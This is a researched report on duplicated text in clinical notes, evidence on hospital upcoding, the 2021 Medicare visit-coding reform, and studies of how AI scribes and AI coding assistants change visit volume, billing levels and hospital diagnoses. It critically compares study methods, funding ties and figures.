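Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates. Of the duplicated text, 54% came from earlier notes by the same author and 46% from notes by someone else. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Part of that rise may be an artifact, because the archive starts in January 2015 and notes from that year had few earlier notes to match.

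The window also misses paraphrase. Changing one word in the middle of an eleven-word sentence makes the whole sentence count as new. The Pennsylvania figure is therefore probably too low, as Steinkamp and colleagues say. The method would also compare these notes with AI drafts poorly, because an AI scribe's rewording of last month's history would count as new text.

The best evidence on length comes from Rule and colleagues, who measured 2.7 million clinic notes by 6,228 authors in 46 specialties. The median length grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. They also compared about a million of the notes with the same author's previous note on the same patient, which avoids the problem of the archive's start date. The median share of identical text rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

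Multiplying these medians gives a rough idea of how much of the growth was note inflation. A typical note had about 209 new words in 2009 and 265 in 2018, so around three-quarters of the extra length repeated the previous note. (The calculation is loose, because the two medians come from different sets of notes.)

Billing may have contributed to the growth, since notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than those for level 3 after adjustment for other factors, but sicker patients also need longer notes. Residents and fellows, whose salaries don't depend on the visit level, wrote notes 26% longer than other doctors did. Doctors who had joined the university more recently also wrote longer notes, for reasons that Rule and colleagues couldn't identify.

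### How an old sentence comes to look new

A signed note has one date and usually one responsible author. A sentence pasted into it appears to have the same date and author, even if it is older or someone else wrote it. Wang compared the result to an email forwarded so often that nobody can tell who wrote the original or when.

Suppose the old hospital letter about Ruth's vascular disease was wrong. Her family doctor types the diagnosis into a note and copies it forward at each visit. A foot specialist copies it from the family doctor, and a hospital resident copies it from the specialist. Three years later it appears in a dozen notes by three authors, and a reviewer who counts mentions will see wide agreement on a diagnosis with one source. If the specialist discovers the mistake and deletes the line, it remains in the other notes. Steinkamp and colleagues describe such errors spreading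 through a record until there are too many copies to correct, in systems with no way to mark a statement as wrong.

Copying also leaves outdated findings in notes. Grattan and colleagues found a note saying that a patient's blood oxygen measurement had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. Both statements were true when first written, but the measurement had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug. Another note reported "no new imaging" in words copied from two days earlier, though the patient had just had two scans to check the position of tubes.

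To see how common this was, they drew 180 resident notes at random from 2022 and kept 173. One reviewer compared the copied text in each note with drug records, orders, radiology reports and other primary data, and found 521 errors across 149 of the notes (86%). Most errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan didn't mention. Another 28% contradicted what had happened, and 11% were stale statements like the one about dobutamine. Only the stale statements became more frequent as the share of copied text rose.

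The 86% is hard to interpret because the reviewer hid the typed and templated text, so a drug missing from the copied part may have been in the typed part. There is also no error rate for typed text to compare it with. An earlier hospital audit found errors in 58% of notes with copied text. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) cites that audit in arguing that AI should give heavily duplicated notes less weight. A 2013 study of outpatients, which Miller also cites, found that copying mistakes contributed to 35.7% of the errors among patients whose charts had copied notes. All three figures show that errors in copied notes are common, but they measure different things, so they don't give a single rate.

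In 18 of the 173 notes in the Oregon review, the physical examination consisted entirely of another author's text. A payer may care more about this smaller number, because the wording would be the same whether the resident examined the patient and found nothing different or did not examine the patient at all. Rule and colleagues point out a related problem with templates, which can insert normal findings for an examination that nobody performed. Most copied findings were true of the patient at some point, but a template's default findings may never have been.

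None of this makes copying dishonest in general. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that it is a rational response to record systems that demand a separate document for each encounter and each author. A doctor who wants colleagues to see that Ruth has had diabetes for years has little choice but to repeat it, since few of them will read back through old notes. In their view, a ban on copying would leave useful facts scattered over hundreds of documents. (Two companies, River Records and TrekIT Health, are among the authors' affiliations, and the paper calls for redesigned record software.)

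### Separating coding from sickness

Before AI, research on payment mostly used "upcoding" in its wider sense, which includes correct diagnoses. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, quotes a definition from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, under which a patient is upcoded if the code is more complex than it would be "if payment were unrelated to complexity". Economists can measure this kind of upcoding without reading patients' charts if they find something that changes the payment but not patients' health.

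*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) examines a technical revision of Medicare's hospital payments. Many diagnosis-related groups came in pairs. Until 1988, the better-paid group in each pair covered patients who had complications or were at least 70, and the lower-paid group covered younger patients without complications. Medicare then dropped the age criterion and recalculated the prices. Prices rose 11% on average for the better-paid groups and fell 6% for the lower-paid groups, according to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of the working paper.

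The incentive depends on the gap between the two prices, so those percentages understate how much it changed. If the top group had paid $5,000 and the bottom one $3,500 (invented prices), the gap would have grown from $1,500 to $2,260, or by about half.

Medicare's payment gap between the top and bottom diagnosis groups widened more in some pairs than in others, and there was no reason for patients' illnesses to change in the same pattern. In a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, Dafny found that hospitals moved more patients into the top group where the gap had widened more, and that for-profit hospitals did so most. The shift brought in an estimated $330 million to $425 million a year. Hospitals didn't admit noticeably more of the affected patients or treat them more intensively, as they probably would have if those patients had become sicker. They spent the extra money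 on care for all their patients. The National Science Foundation, the National Institute on Aging and NBER, an economics research organization, supported the research.

*Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001), a working paper that led to a 2004 article, compared upcoding at hospitals by ownership. It examined pneumonia and respiratory infections because the two are hard to tell apart at the bedside and respiratory infections paid about $2,000 more. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed not-for-profit, 23 at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 at those that converted to for-profit status. Upcoding by this measure dropped significantly after 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity.

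Payment is a much simpler explanation for this pattern than sickness. For sickness to explain it, severe infections would have had to be more common at for-profit hospitals, especially those that had changed ownership, and then decline when the lawsuits began. The drop doesn't show that every code the hospitals stopped using was false, though, since hospitals afraid of lawsuits may also stop using correct codes. Ownership doesn't fully explain the upcoding either, because not-for-profit hospitals in markets with many for-profit competitors upcoded almost as much as those competitors.

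In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019) tried to separate false codes from true ones that hospitals had previously found too laborious to document. They used all Medicare hospital claims from 2005 to 2009. In late 2007, Medicare tightened the rules for secondary diagnoses, so a chronic disease often raised the payment only if the record showed an acute complication. Hospitals with electronic records handled the new demand for detail better, and their share of stays in top-paying groups rose by 1.64 percentage points relative to other hospitals.

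That result fits either explanation, so Gowrisankaran and colleagues turned to conditions that cost hospitals money. From late 2008, Medicare penalized hospitals for certain preventable complications, such as urinary infections from a catheter. Hospitals with electronic records also reported relatively more of these complications, mainly because they better documented whether the patient had the condition on arrival. Hospitals that were only padding their bills wouldn't report more conditions that lost them money. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of documenting care mattered more than invented severity after 2007, and that Medicare would pay $1.04 billion more a year if every hospital coded like the early adopters.

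This is the best pre-AI evidence for hospitals' current defense of coding assistants. It is still indirect, because a hospital can record catheter infections honestly and also upcode its pneumonia cases. At least one of the three also disclosed a potentially relevant financial relationship.

Upcoding is harder to measure in Medicare Advantage, because healthier people may choose private plans and a simple comparison of risk scores would mix their health with the plans' coding. Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided this problem in *Upcoding* by tracking the average risk score of whole counties, with private and traditional members together. When healthy people move from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the county's average stays the same unless they get more diagnoses than they would have otherwise. For example, if 10% of a county's members move to plans that code 10% more intensively, the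 average rises by about 1%.

Geruso and Layton used such changes to estimate that private plans generated risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. MedPAC's projection of about 10% for 2026 is within that range. Geruso and Layton also found heavier coding where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organization, which is consistent with independent doctors having less incentive to code heavily.

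Following the same patients over time is another way to hold health roughly constant. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) covers Florida patients hospitalized between 2016 and 2018, both before and after they joined Medicare at 65. Their Medicare stays had 0.8 more recorded diagnoses than their stays under commercial insurance, and 2.0 more than stays they had to pay for themselves, on a base of roughly 14 per stay. The model adjusts for age and number of earlier stays, but repeat patients accumulate diagnoses anyway, so some of the difference may be real illness.

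The intensity of care that hospitals coded was still rising in the years just before AI scribes. According to Medical Economics, a RAND study of five states found that hospitals documented the highest intensity of care 41% more often in 2019 than in 2011, at an extra cost of $14.6 billion in 2019. *Diagnosis-Related Group Payment Systems and Hospital Efficiency, Quality, and Coding Behavior*, a 2026 review, reports that the study covered about 37.9 million discharges and attributed up to two-thirds of the growth to coding.

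### When Medicare stopped paying for long histories

Until the end of 2020, the billing level of an office visit depended partly on how much history and examination the note recorded. Many doctors blamed this rule for their long notes. A review of systems, in which the doctor asks about each part of the body in turn, could help justify a higher level even if the patient had come about a rash.

On January 1, 2021, Medicare and the AMA, which maintains the codes, removed that reward. FPM, a journal for family doctors, explained at the time that the billing level would depend only on decision making or total time, and it still does. If payment was the reason notes were as long as they were, they should have become shorter after the change.

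*Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022), a set of slides on a study with Pennsylvania and Minnesota colleagues, covers 303,547 clinicians, all the American outpatient users of Epic, from September 2020 to April 2021. After the E/M guidelines changed, average note length and time in the record system stayed the same, at least at first. The share of visits billed at level 3 immediately fell by 2.6 percentage points, while level 4 visits rose by 1.1 points and level 5 visits rose by 1.9 points, an increase of nearly a quarter for level 5. The published article puts the fall in level 3 at 2.41 points, according to Physician's Weekly. A federal research agency funded Apathy's position.

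Billing shifted much more in some specialties. In a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute, Apathy reports that dermatologists billed 34% of their visits at level 4 after the change, up from 22%. The shift in levels alone would raise payments for these visits by about 12% in dermatology and 3% in primary care.

Most of this probably isn't upcoding, because the definition of each level had changed. If Ruth's numbness had worsened in 2020 and her doctor had started a new drug but written only a brief history and examination, the note might have supported only level 3. In 2021, the same visit and note would have qualified for level 4 on the decision alone. The new rule may also have made exaggeration easier, but the study didn't review charts, so it can't show whether that happened.

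Four months is a short time to change a habit, so later evidence is useful. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) tracked documentation time instead of note length for 18,392 physicians on a rival record system, Cerner, until the end of 2021. A year after the reform, doctors spent 7 to 16 seconds less on documentation per visit, depending on specialty, compared with the 19 seconds Medicare had expected to save. Documentation time had already been falling slightly before the reform.

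*Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 87 primary care physicians at UCSF, and 84% reported spending less time and effort on the review of systems after the changes. But the doctors who felt the most relief weren't the ones whose measured time had fallen. The AMA, which had helped write the new rules, paid for the study and employed some of its authors. The reform may have made notes less tiresome to write without making them quicker. According to Medical Xpress (2022), an AMA editorial on the Epic study warned that length and time are imperfect measures of burden.

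Apathy's distinction between centralized and diffuse changes offers one explanation for why the codes changed so much faster than the text. A billing department can apply a new rule to every doctor on the same morning, and higher levels bring in more money immediately. Shortening notes requires thousands of doctors to edit their own templates for no extra pay. Notes also have legal and clinical uses that the reform did not change.

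Data from the clinicians who did shorten their notes support this explanation. Shorter templates accounted for 55% to 64% of the net reduction, and among those who wrote the longest notes, less copying accounted for another 27%. Inserting a template takes almost no time, so cutting it saves hardly any. Redesigning the templates themselves can shorten notes much more. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* describes a doctor-led redesign across three hospital campuses that cut the length of the average inpatient note by 40%.

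The reform is also a rough test of Frankel and Kartik's advice to give manipulable text less weight. Medicare cut the weight of history and examination in setting visit levels to zero, but clinicians kept writing both. In the model, giving text less weight reduces inflation because each alteration takes effort. With templates, removing text is what takes effort, so a payer that gives wordy notes less weight may wait years for shorter ones. Notes could get shorter sooner with AI scribes if a vendor can shorten every customer's notes by changing one setting, but the 2021 evidence doesn't test that.

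Because the new rules applied to every clinician at once, none of these studies had an unaffected group for comparison, and the pandemic was changing the mix of visits over the same months. If a doctor started using a scribe between 2020 and 2024, comparing her bills from those two years would attribute the effects of the reform to the scribe. Emergency departments adopted similar rules in January 2023, and *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* found that at five sites, level 4 visits rose by about 7 percentage points and level 3 visits fell by about 8, compared with the same months of the two previous years. Before-and-after figures for doctors who use a scribe therefore need to be compared with figures for similar doctors who worked under the same rules without one.

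## Outpatient billing after doctors adopt AI scribes

Insurers and health systems at PHTI's workshop agreed that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. These participants have money at stake, and their impression doesn't show how much of the rise came from scribes. Three studies published in 2026 offer better evidence because they compare doctors with and without scribes over the same months. All three found more visits and more billing among the doctors with scribes, but their estimates of the increase differ widely.

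A doctor's billing can rise because she sees more patients or because she bills more per visit. With more visits, the payer spends more but also gets more care. Higher billing per visit is harder to interpret, since it can come from more difficult cases, fuller notes about the same work, or upcoding. An estimate of the total increase is therefore more useful if it separates the number of visits from the billing per visit.

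### 1.2 million visits at UCSF

UCSF Health began offering AI scribes to its attending physicians in August 2023 and widened the offer in March 2024. Physicians chose whether and when to use one, and did not have to see more patients in return. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 of these physicians from January 2023 to April 2025, of whom 698 adopted a scribe.

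Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in adopters' billing and subtracts the change among colleagues without a scribe in the same weeks. This comparison removes the effect of a new coding rule that affects everyone, as well as any fixed difference between doctors, such as a habit of billing high. It works only if billing in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the scribes, as it did before adoption.

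Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week than the comparison group and had 0.80 more visits. They also billed 0.04 more units per visit, an estimate based on 1.2 million visits. UCSF gives the weekly gains as 5.8% for units and 2.8% for visits, so the change per visit is roughly:

1.058 ÷ 1.028 = 1.029

Visits and billing per visit each rose by nearly 3%, so about half of the weekly gain in billing came from extra visits and half from higher billing per visit. This split is rough because the 95% confidence interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week. The interval for the rise in billing per visit is 0.02 to 0.07 units. Even a rise of 0.02 units, applied to about 29 visits a week, would account for nearly a third of the gain, so extra visits are unlikely to explain all of it.

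A rise of 0.04 units is small enough that an auditor who read twenty of one doctor's notes would probably not notice it. If the whole rise came from visits moving from level 3 to level 4, that would be about one visit in 30, or one in 15 if the study counted only the part of each unit that pays for the physician's own work.

Holmgren and colleagues value the weekly gain at $3,044 a year per physician, using Medicare's 2025 rates and 52 working weeks. Private insurers often pay more. Part of the study's funding came from Ken and Kathy Hao's gift to a UCSF program that monitors clinical AI.

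Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups. UCSF takes this as a sign that AI-drafted notes met payers' standards, but insurers usually decide whether to pay for an office visit without seeing the note. A claim paid at a lower level than billed may also not count as a denial. The result shows that insurers accepted the extra billing, but it is weak evidence that the notes supported it.

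### When the scribe changes the measure of illness

Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for how ill each patient was, so that a doctor whose patients became sicker wouldn't look like one who had started billing more aggressively. They calculated the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds points for serious conditions such as heart failure and cancer, over the year before each visit. But the index depends on what doctors record. If a scribe adds more of a patient's conditions to the chart, the score goes up even though the patient is no sicker, and the adjustment counts some of the extra billing as the result of illness.

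Suppose the scribe really adds 0.05 units per visit. After some months of AI-drafted notes, the average patient's score has risen by 0.2 points, and each point usually goes with 0.05 more units. The model then assigns 0.01 units to illness and reports an effect of 0.04. (All of these inputs are invented.)

Some evidence suggests that recorded illness rises. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study at Texas Oncology in which diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with an AI scribe. They also cite Riverside Health in Virginia, where the number of diagnoses per visit that count toward risk adjustment rose by 14%, though that figure comes from Abridge, which sold Riverside the scribe.

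The hidden part at UCSF is probably small. For the first visits after adoption, the index is based on a year of notes written without a scribe. It also covers fewer than twenty kinds of condition and counts each one once, so most extra diagnoses wouldn't change it. The problem would be worse in a study with several years of follow-up. Researchers can avoid it by fixing each patient's score at its value before the doctor adopted the scribe.

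The model also adjusts for the length of the visit and whether the doctor billed by time, either of which a scribe could change. If doctors began billing by time more often because the recording showed how many minutes they had spent, the model would remove that part of the effect too. But these adjustments also make longer visits a less likely explanation for the 0.04 units. That figure is probably a low estimate of the scribe's total effect on billing per visit, and a reasonable estimate of how much more a payer spends on a visit of the same length with a patient who looks equally ill on paper.

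### Five academic centers

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) covered 8,581 clinicians at UCSF and four other centers: Mass General Brigham, Emory, Yale New Haven and UC Davis. UCSF supplied 552 of the 1,809 adopters, so the two studies overlap.

Clinicians with access to an AI scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have used some of the saved time for other work there. They also had 0.49 more visits a week, an increase of 1.7%.

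These extra visits are relative to the comparison group. In the unadjusted averages, weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among everyone else. Someone who compared only the adopters' averages before and after would have concluded that scribes reduce the number of patients a doctor sees.

To estimate revenue, Rotenstein and colleagues multiplied the number of visits at each level by Medicare's 2025 rate. Access to a scribe was associated with $167 more revenue per clinician per month. An extra half visit a week is about two visits a month, and at 2026 rates two level 3 or level 4 visits bring in roughly $120 to $290, depending on the level and whether they take place in a hospital facility. Extra volume could therefore explain all of the $167. The researchers think higher visit levels may also have contributed, but they don't separate the two effects.

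At Medicare rates, the gain also wouldn't cover the price of the software. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, puts a subscription at $300 to $500 per user a month, which is more than either the $167 or UCSF's $254 a month ($3,044 ÷ 12). Neprash expects some organizations to press clinicians to add visits to recover the cost. None of the five centers required this, so their results may understate what happens where managers require extra visits.

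### A 20 percent gain, and whether it was care or coding

The largest estimate with a comparison group comes from Aslim and colleagues, who studied 1,868 physicians in the network that uses Abridge. The network gave physicians access at different times between May 2024 and November 2025 without telling them the exact date in advance, and the economists compared those who had access with those still waiting. If doctors who were about to get busier signed up first, this estimate would be less biased than UCSF's.

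After getting access to an AI scribe, physicians had five to six more visits a month and about three more visits at level 4 or 5. Their billed work rose by about 20%, measured in work relative value units (RVUs), which reflect the physician's own effort. Many employment contracts pay a bonus based on these units, so the doctor who signs the note often has a financial stake in the visit's billing level.

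The 20% is hard to reconcile with the study's other numbers. Aslim and colleagues report a gain of 35 work units a month on an average of 226.8. They call this a 21% increase, but it is 15%. The extra visits and higher levels don't add up to 35 units either. An established patient's visit earns 2.80 units at level 5, so six extra visits would add at most 16.8. If three existing visits also moved from level 3, at 1.30 units, to level 5, that would add another 4.5. This generous total of 21.3 leaves about 14 units unexplained. New-patient visits earn more units, and procedures may have increased, but the study doesn't report either separately.

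Physicians averaged 29 AI-drafted notes a month, so 35 extra units works out to about 1.2 per note, nearly the value of a level 3 visit. Time saved on those notes might have let doctors do other work, but the effect is still surprisingly large for a tool that most doctors used on a minority of their patients.

The study then makes a stronger claim, that the move to higher levels reflects "care that was actually delivered rather than an increase in coding intensity". Its reason is that the scribe captures each visit more completely, but this is an assumption that the study's data can't test.

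It isn't clear that the mix of visits changed. The outcome is the number of level 4 and 5 visits, which made up three of the five or six extra visits, or 50% to 60%. In many American health systems, more than half of established patients' visits are already at those levels, so adding ordinary visits would produce the same three without any shift toward complexity.

If the mix did change, only evidence from outside the note, such as prescriptions, test orders or visit lengths before and after adoption, could show that the doctors delivered more care. Audio exists only for visits with the scribe, so it can't show what happened in earlier visits. Aslim and colleagues have access to the network's complete records and planned to analyze them in a later version.

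The claim also equates coding intensity with upcoding. Fuller notes about the same work would raise coding intensity even if every higher billing level were correct. Elsewhere the economists write more cautiously that the shift "need not indicate upcoding", which is all their evidence supports.

Abridge supported the study, and the paper opens with a quotation from its chief executive. The billing outcomes came from the network's own records, so the company had less opportunity to influence the 20% figure. But the argument that fuller notes are accurate relies on Abridge's account of its own product.

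### Six health systems without a comparison group

In March 2026 the analytics company Trilliant Health published *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*. The study uses insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced AI scribes, and reports the share of office visits billed at level 4 or 5 from 2018 to 2024.

| System | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
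|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

High-level visits became more common in all six systems, but this can't be attributed to scribes. Most of the study period predates their wide use, and it spans the 2021 change in how doctors choose visit levels. There is also no comparison group of systems without scribes. An earlier Trilliant analysis provides a rough comparison. In physician offices generally, the share of visits at level 4 for established patients rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. That is 6.5 percentage points in five years, compared with 7 to 12 points for levels 4 and 5 together in the six systems over six years. Much of the increase in the six systems was therefore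 probably part of a general rise.

Trilliant also compares 2021 with 2024, when the new rules applied in both years, by type of diagnosis. For established patients, the high-level share rose in every category. It rose only about 2 points for skin and ear diseases, but from 46.6% to 62.9% for "factors influencing health status", which includes checkups and screening. For new patients with eye diseases, the share fell from 64.1% to 59.0%. A scribe that simply raised the billing level of every visit would have produced a more even pattern, though the unevenness could also arise because doctors in some specialties used scribes more often than others.

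Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because scribes follow rules and because a rise at unrelated health systems would take some kind of conspiracy. Neither reason rules out upcoding. Language models don't draft notes by fixed rules, and they sometimes make statements up. And if several health systems buy scribes from the same few vendors, one default setting could raise billing levels at all of them without anyone intending it. Trilliant's stronger point is that recordings would let payers check claims, including how long the visit lasted, but that works only while someone keeps the recordings.

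### What vendors and their customers report

Vendors' revenue claims are usually several times larger than the estimates from UCSF or the five centers. One of the few such claims with a published method comes from McLeod Health, a nonacademic system in the Carolinas. Frost, Collier and colleagues describe in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (2026) how McLeod tested four scribes on 15 scripted visits. Physicians, billing experts and others judged the notes on accuracy, readability and billing quality without knowing which vendor had produced them. McLeod therefore chose its scribe partly for how well the notes supported billing claims.

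In McLeod's 90-day pilot, which began in October 2024, level 4 visits by established patients rose by 3.8% and established-patient volume rose by 8.5%. Frost and colleagues project a gain of $2,629 per provider per month. For a doctor who had 250 established-patient visits a month before the pilot, an 8.5% increase is 21 more visits, worth about $2,000 to $2,900 at 2026 office rates. If the 3.8% means percentage points, about ten visits moved from level 3 to level 4, worth about $400. Most of the projected gain would then come from volume, even though McLeod's leaders had asked doctors to use the saved time to cut after-hours work instead of seeing more patients.

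The pilot had no comparison group, so seasonal changes may account for some of the extra visits. McLeod limited it to physicians who ranked in the top 30% for documentation efficiency, and counted only those who used the scribe in more than 20% of visits. The time measurements cover only 23 people. McLeod carried out the revenue analysis with the vendor as part of a routine evaluation, and the vendor charged no usage fees during the pilot. McLeod did check the vendor's data against its own records and found no discrepancies.

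A second account of the same pilot doesn't match the first. Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains* names the vendor as Suki and reports an initial gain of $1,004 per provider a month after the subscription fee, with 18% more patients. It says the gain reached $2,629 only after the pilot. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, covers a PHTI report that warns of rising costs and cites one system's gain of $1,004 per provider a month, apparently the same number. The figure was first used to promote the product and is now used as evidence against it, but both uses seem to rest on a single source.

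Fierce Healthcare also reports that FMOL Health in Louisiana had 6.5% more level 4 visits by established patients, worth $862 per user a month, and 22% more patients. Dai and colleagues list an 11% rise in work units at Riverside, published by Abridge. They also cite a report of more high-level visits at Northwestern Medicine, produced by Northwestern and Microsoft, whose Nuance division makes the scribe.

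According to Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI*, PHTI's 2025 evaluation found that MultiCare and Ochsner Health noted increases in billing, while other systems reported no impact. Vendors have little reason to publish case studies of customers whose billing didn't change.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The table puts the main figures side by side, converted to weekly visits and monthly dollars where possible.

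| Source | Who counts as a user | Comparison group | Extra visits | Billing gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Anyone with access | Clinicians without access | 0.49 a week (1.7%) | $167, office visits only |
| Holmgren and colleagues | Anyone with access | Physicians without access | 0.80 a week (2.8%) | $254 (5.8%) |
| Aslim and colleagues | Anyone with access | Physicians still waiting | 1.2 to 1.4 a week | 35 work units (15% or 21%) |
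| Frost and colleagues | Pilot users above 20% of visits | None | 8.5% | $2,629, projected |

Results vary partly because studies differ in whom they count as a user. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a 2026 account from Cleveland Clinic, notes this difference and reports that benefits grow with the share of visits in which a clinician uses the tool. Only about 32% of adopters in the five centers used their scribe in at least half of visits. They had 1.0 more visit a week, twice the average increase for all adopters. Clinicians with fuller schedules may simply find the scribe more useful, so heavier use would not necessarily double everyone's gain.

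The type of clinician also matters. In the five centers, attending physicians had only 0.24 more visits a week, an estimate that could be zero, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants had 1.9 more. Timing may also contribute, because Rotenstein and colleagues have robust estimates for only about five months after adoption, and at UCSF the gain in billed units grew over time.

The dollar figures differ even more than the percentages because organizations value visits differently. Suki claims that its users have 5% more encounters, worth $54,000 a year per user, according to Fierce Healthcare. That is about eighteen times the $3,044 per physician that UCSF calculated for a 5.8% increase in billed units. These figures imply that a Suki user normally brings in about $1.1 million a year and a UCSF physician about $52,000. UCSF applied Medicare's rate to each physician's own units, while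 Suki's base is probably closer to everything a health system earns from a doctor's patients, including tests and facility fees.

None of this fully explains why the Abridge study by Aslim and colleagues found a much larger effect than UCSF. Both studied academic systems and counted everyone with access. UCSF adjusted for visit length and recorded illness, and the Abridge study's main model did not, but the adjustment would have to hide more than half of the effect to turn 15% into 5.8%. Until the missing 14 units are explained, UCSF's estimate of a few percent more billing per doctor, about half of it from higher billing per visit, is the better guide to what a payer should expect.

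### The Medicare claims study

*New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence* (McDill, 2026) describes a nationwide study by a University of Minnesota team led by Neprash and Paige Nong. The researchers will use Medicare claims to compare clinicians at health systems before and after the system adopted scribes. They will measure the number of visits, the diagnoses recorded per visit, the services billed and the share of high-level visits. They also plan to estimate how much of any change in spending comes from clinicians seeing more patients and how much comes from more intensive coding.

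The existing studies mostly lack that division. A national sample would also include community practices, where doctors often see more patients than at academic centers. If the researchers date adoption by the system's decision instead of the doctor's, enthusiastic volunteers will distort the results less, but the estimates will average in many doctors who rarely open the software.

Neprash worries that scribes could turn preventive visits into problem-based ones, a change that may show up in claims but that studies of visit levels can miss. If Ruth mentions her numb feet at a free annual checkup, the scribe records it, and the practice may then bill for a problem visit as well. Ruth might not find out until she gets a bill for her share.

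The National Institute for Health Care Management (NIHCM) Foundation is funding the study with a $49,996 grant, and NIHCM's *Policy Research Grants* describes data on privately insured people as well as Medicare patients. The university expected the team to finish in December 2026, and no results had appeared by the start of that month. Medicare claims contain codes but no notes, so the study can measure how much more intensively doctors with scribes code, but not how often the higher codes are correct.

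## Hospital diagnoses added with AI coding tools

An AI coding assistant can use a blood test result that nobody discussed to find a secondary diagnosis worth thousands of dollars to a hospital. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of health insurers, released two analyses in 2026 of what such diagnoses cost its member companies. Both use insurance claims, which clearly show that hospitals recorded more diagnoses but are much weaker evidence of why.

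### From a blood test to a higher payment

Nadia, another invented patient, gives birth by cesarean section. Her hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, is 12.0 grams per deciliter before the operation and 9.4 the next morning. Some drop is normal because every birth involves some bleeding. Her doctor orders a second test, prescribes iron tablets and writes that she is doing well. The note doesn't mention anemia.

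The coding assistant reads the laboratory results along with the notes. It links the drop in hemoglobin to the operation and proposes acute posthemorrhagic anemia (code D62), a shortage of red blood cells after sudden bleeding. Coders generally can't turn a laboratory value into a diagnosis by themselves, so the software sends the doctor a question. The doctor agrees with a click, and the hospital adds D62 to the claim.

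D62 counts as a complication, so it moves her stay from the lowest of the three payment groups for cesarean births to the middle one. If her insurer pays $12,000 for the lowest group and $15,000 for the middle one (invented prices), the click adds $3,000 to the payment. It would add nothing if the claim already listed another complication. In RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a rebuttal of the first Blue Cross analysis, nurse and coding specialist Cheryl Ericson stresses that many secondary diagnoses don't raise the bill. Only about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes count as complications or major complications.

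Official guidelines let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis if it required clinical evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, a longer stay, or extra nursing care or monitoring. Nadia's second test and iron tablets probably qualify. The case for reporting her anemia would be weaker if the hospital repeated the test for every cesarean patient and her doctor did nothing else. Ericson wouldn't ask a surgeon about anemia in that situation, because routine monitoring uses no additional resources.

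Even if Nadia's code is accurate and the rules allow it, her insurer may have a reasonable complaint about the price. According to Ericson, Medicare counted a condition as a complication if it would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75% of patients. If software finds many mild cases that add no days, hospitals collect money for care those patients didn't need. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the newly captured diagnoses are legitimate but some "clinically just don't really matter" (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026).

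### Three years of Blue Cross claims

The first analysis, published in March, was *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026). Blue Health Intelligence (BHI), the association's data analytics partner, produced it using hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025, from plans with about 62 million members. The study includes only diagnoses and procedures whose payment groups have more than one severity level, and counts a stay as complex if the hospital billed it with a complication or major complication.

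The researchers split hospitals with at least 500 admissions into two groups, the tenth whose complex share grew most and the rest. For births, they instead split hospitals by whether the share of maternity stays coded with D62 had grown by more than 30%.

| Hospitals | Share of stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-growing tenth | Complex | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Other nine-tenths | Complex | 51.2% | 55.4% |
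| Anemia coding up more than 30% | Maternity stays with anemia | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anemia coding up more than 30% | Maternity stays with a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
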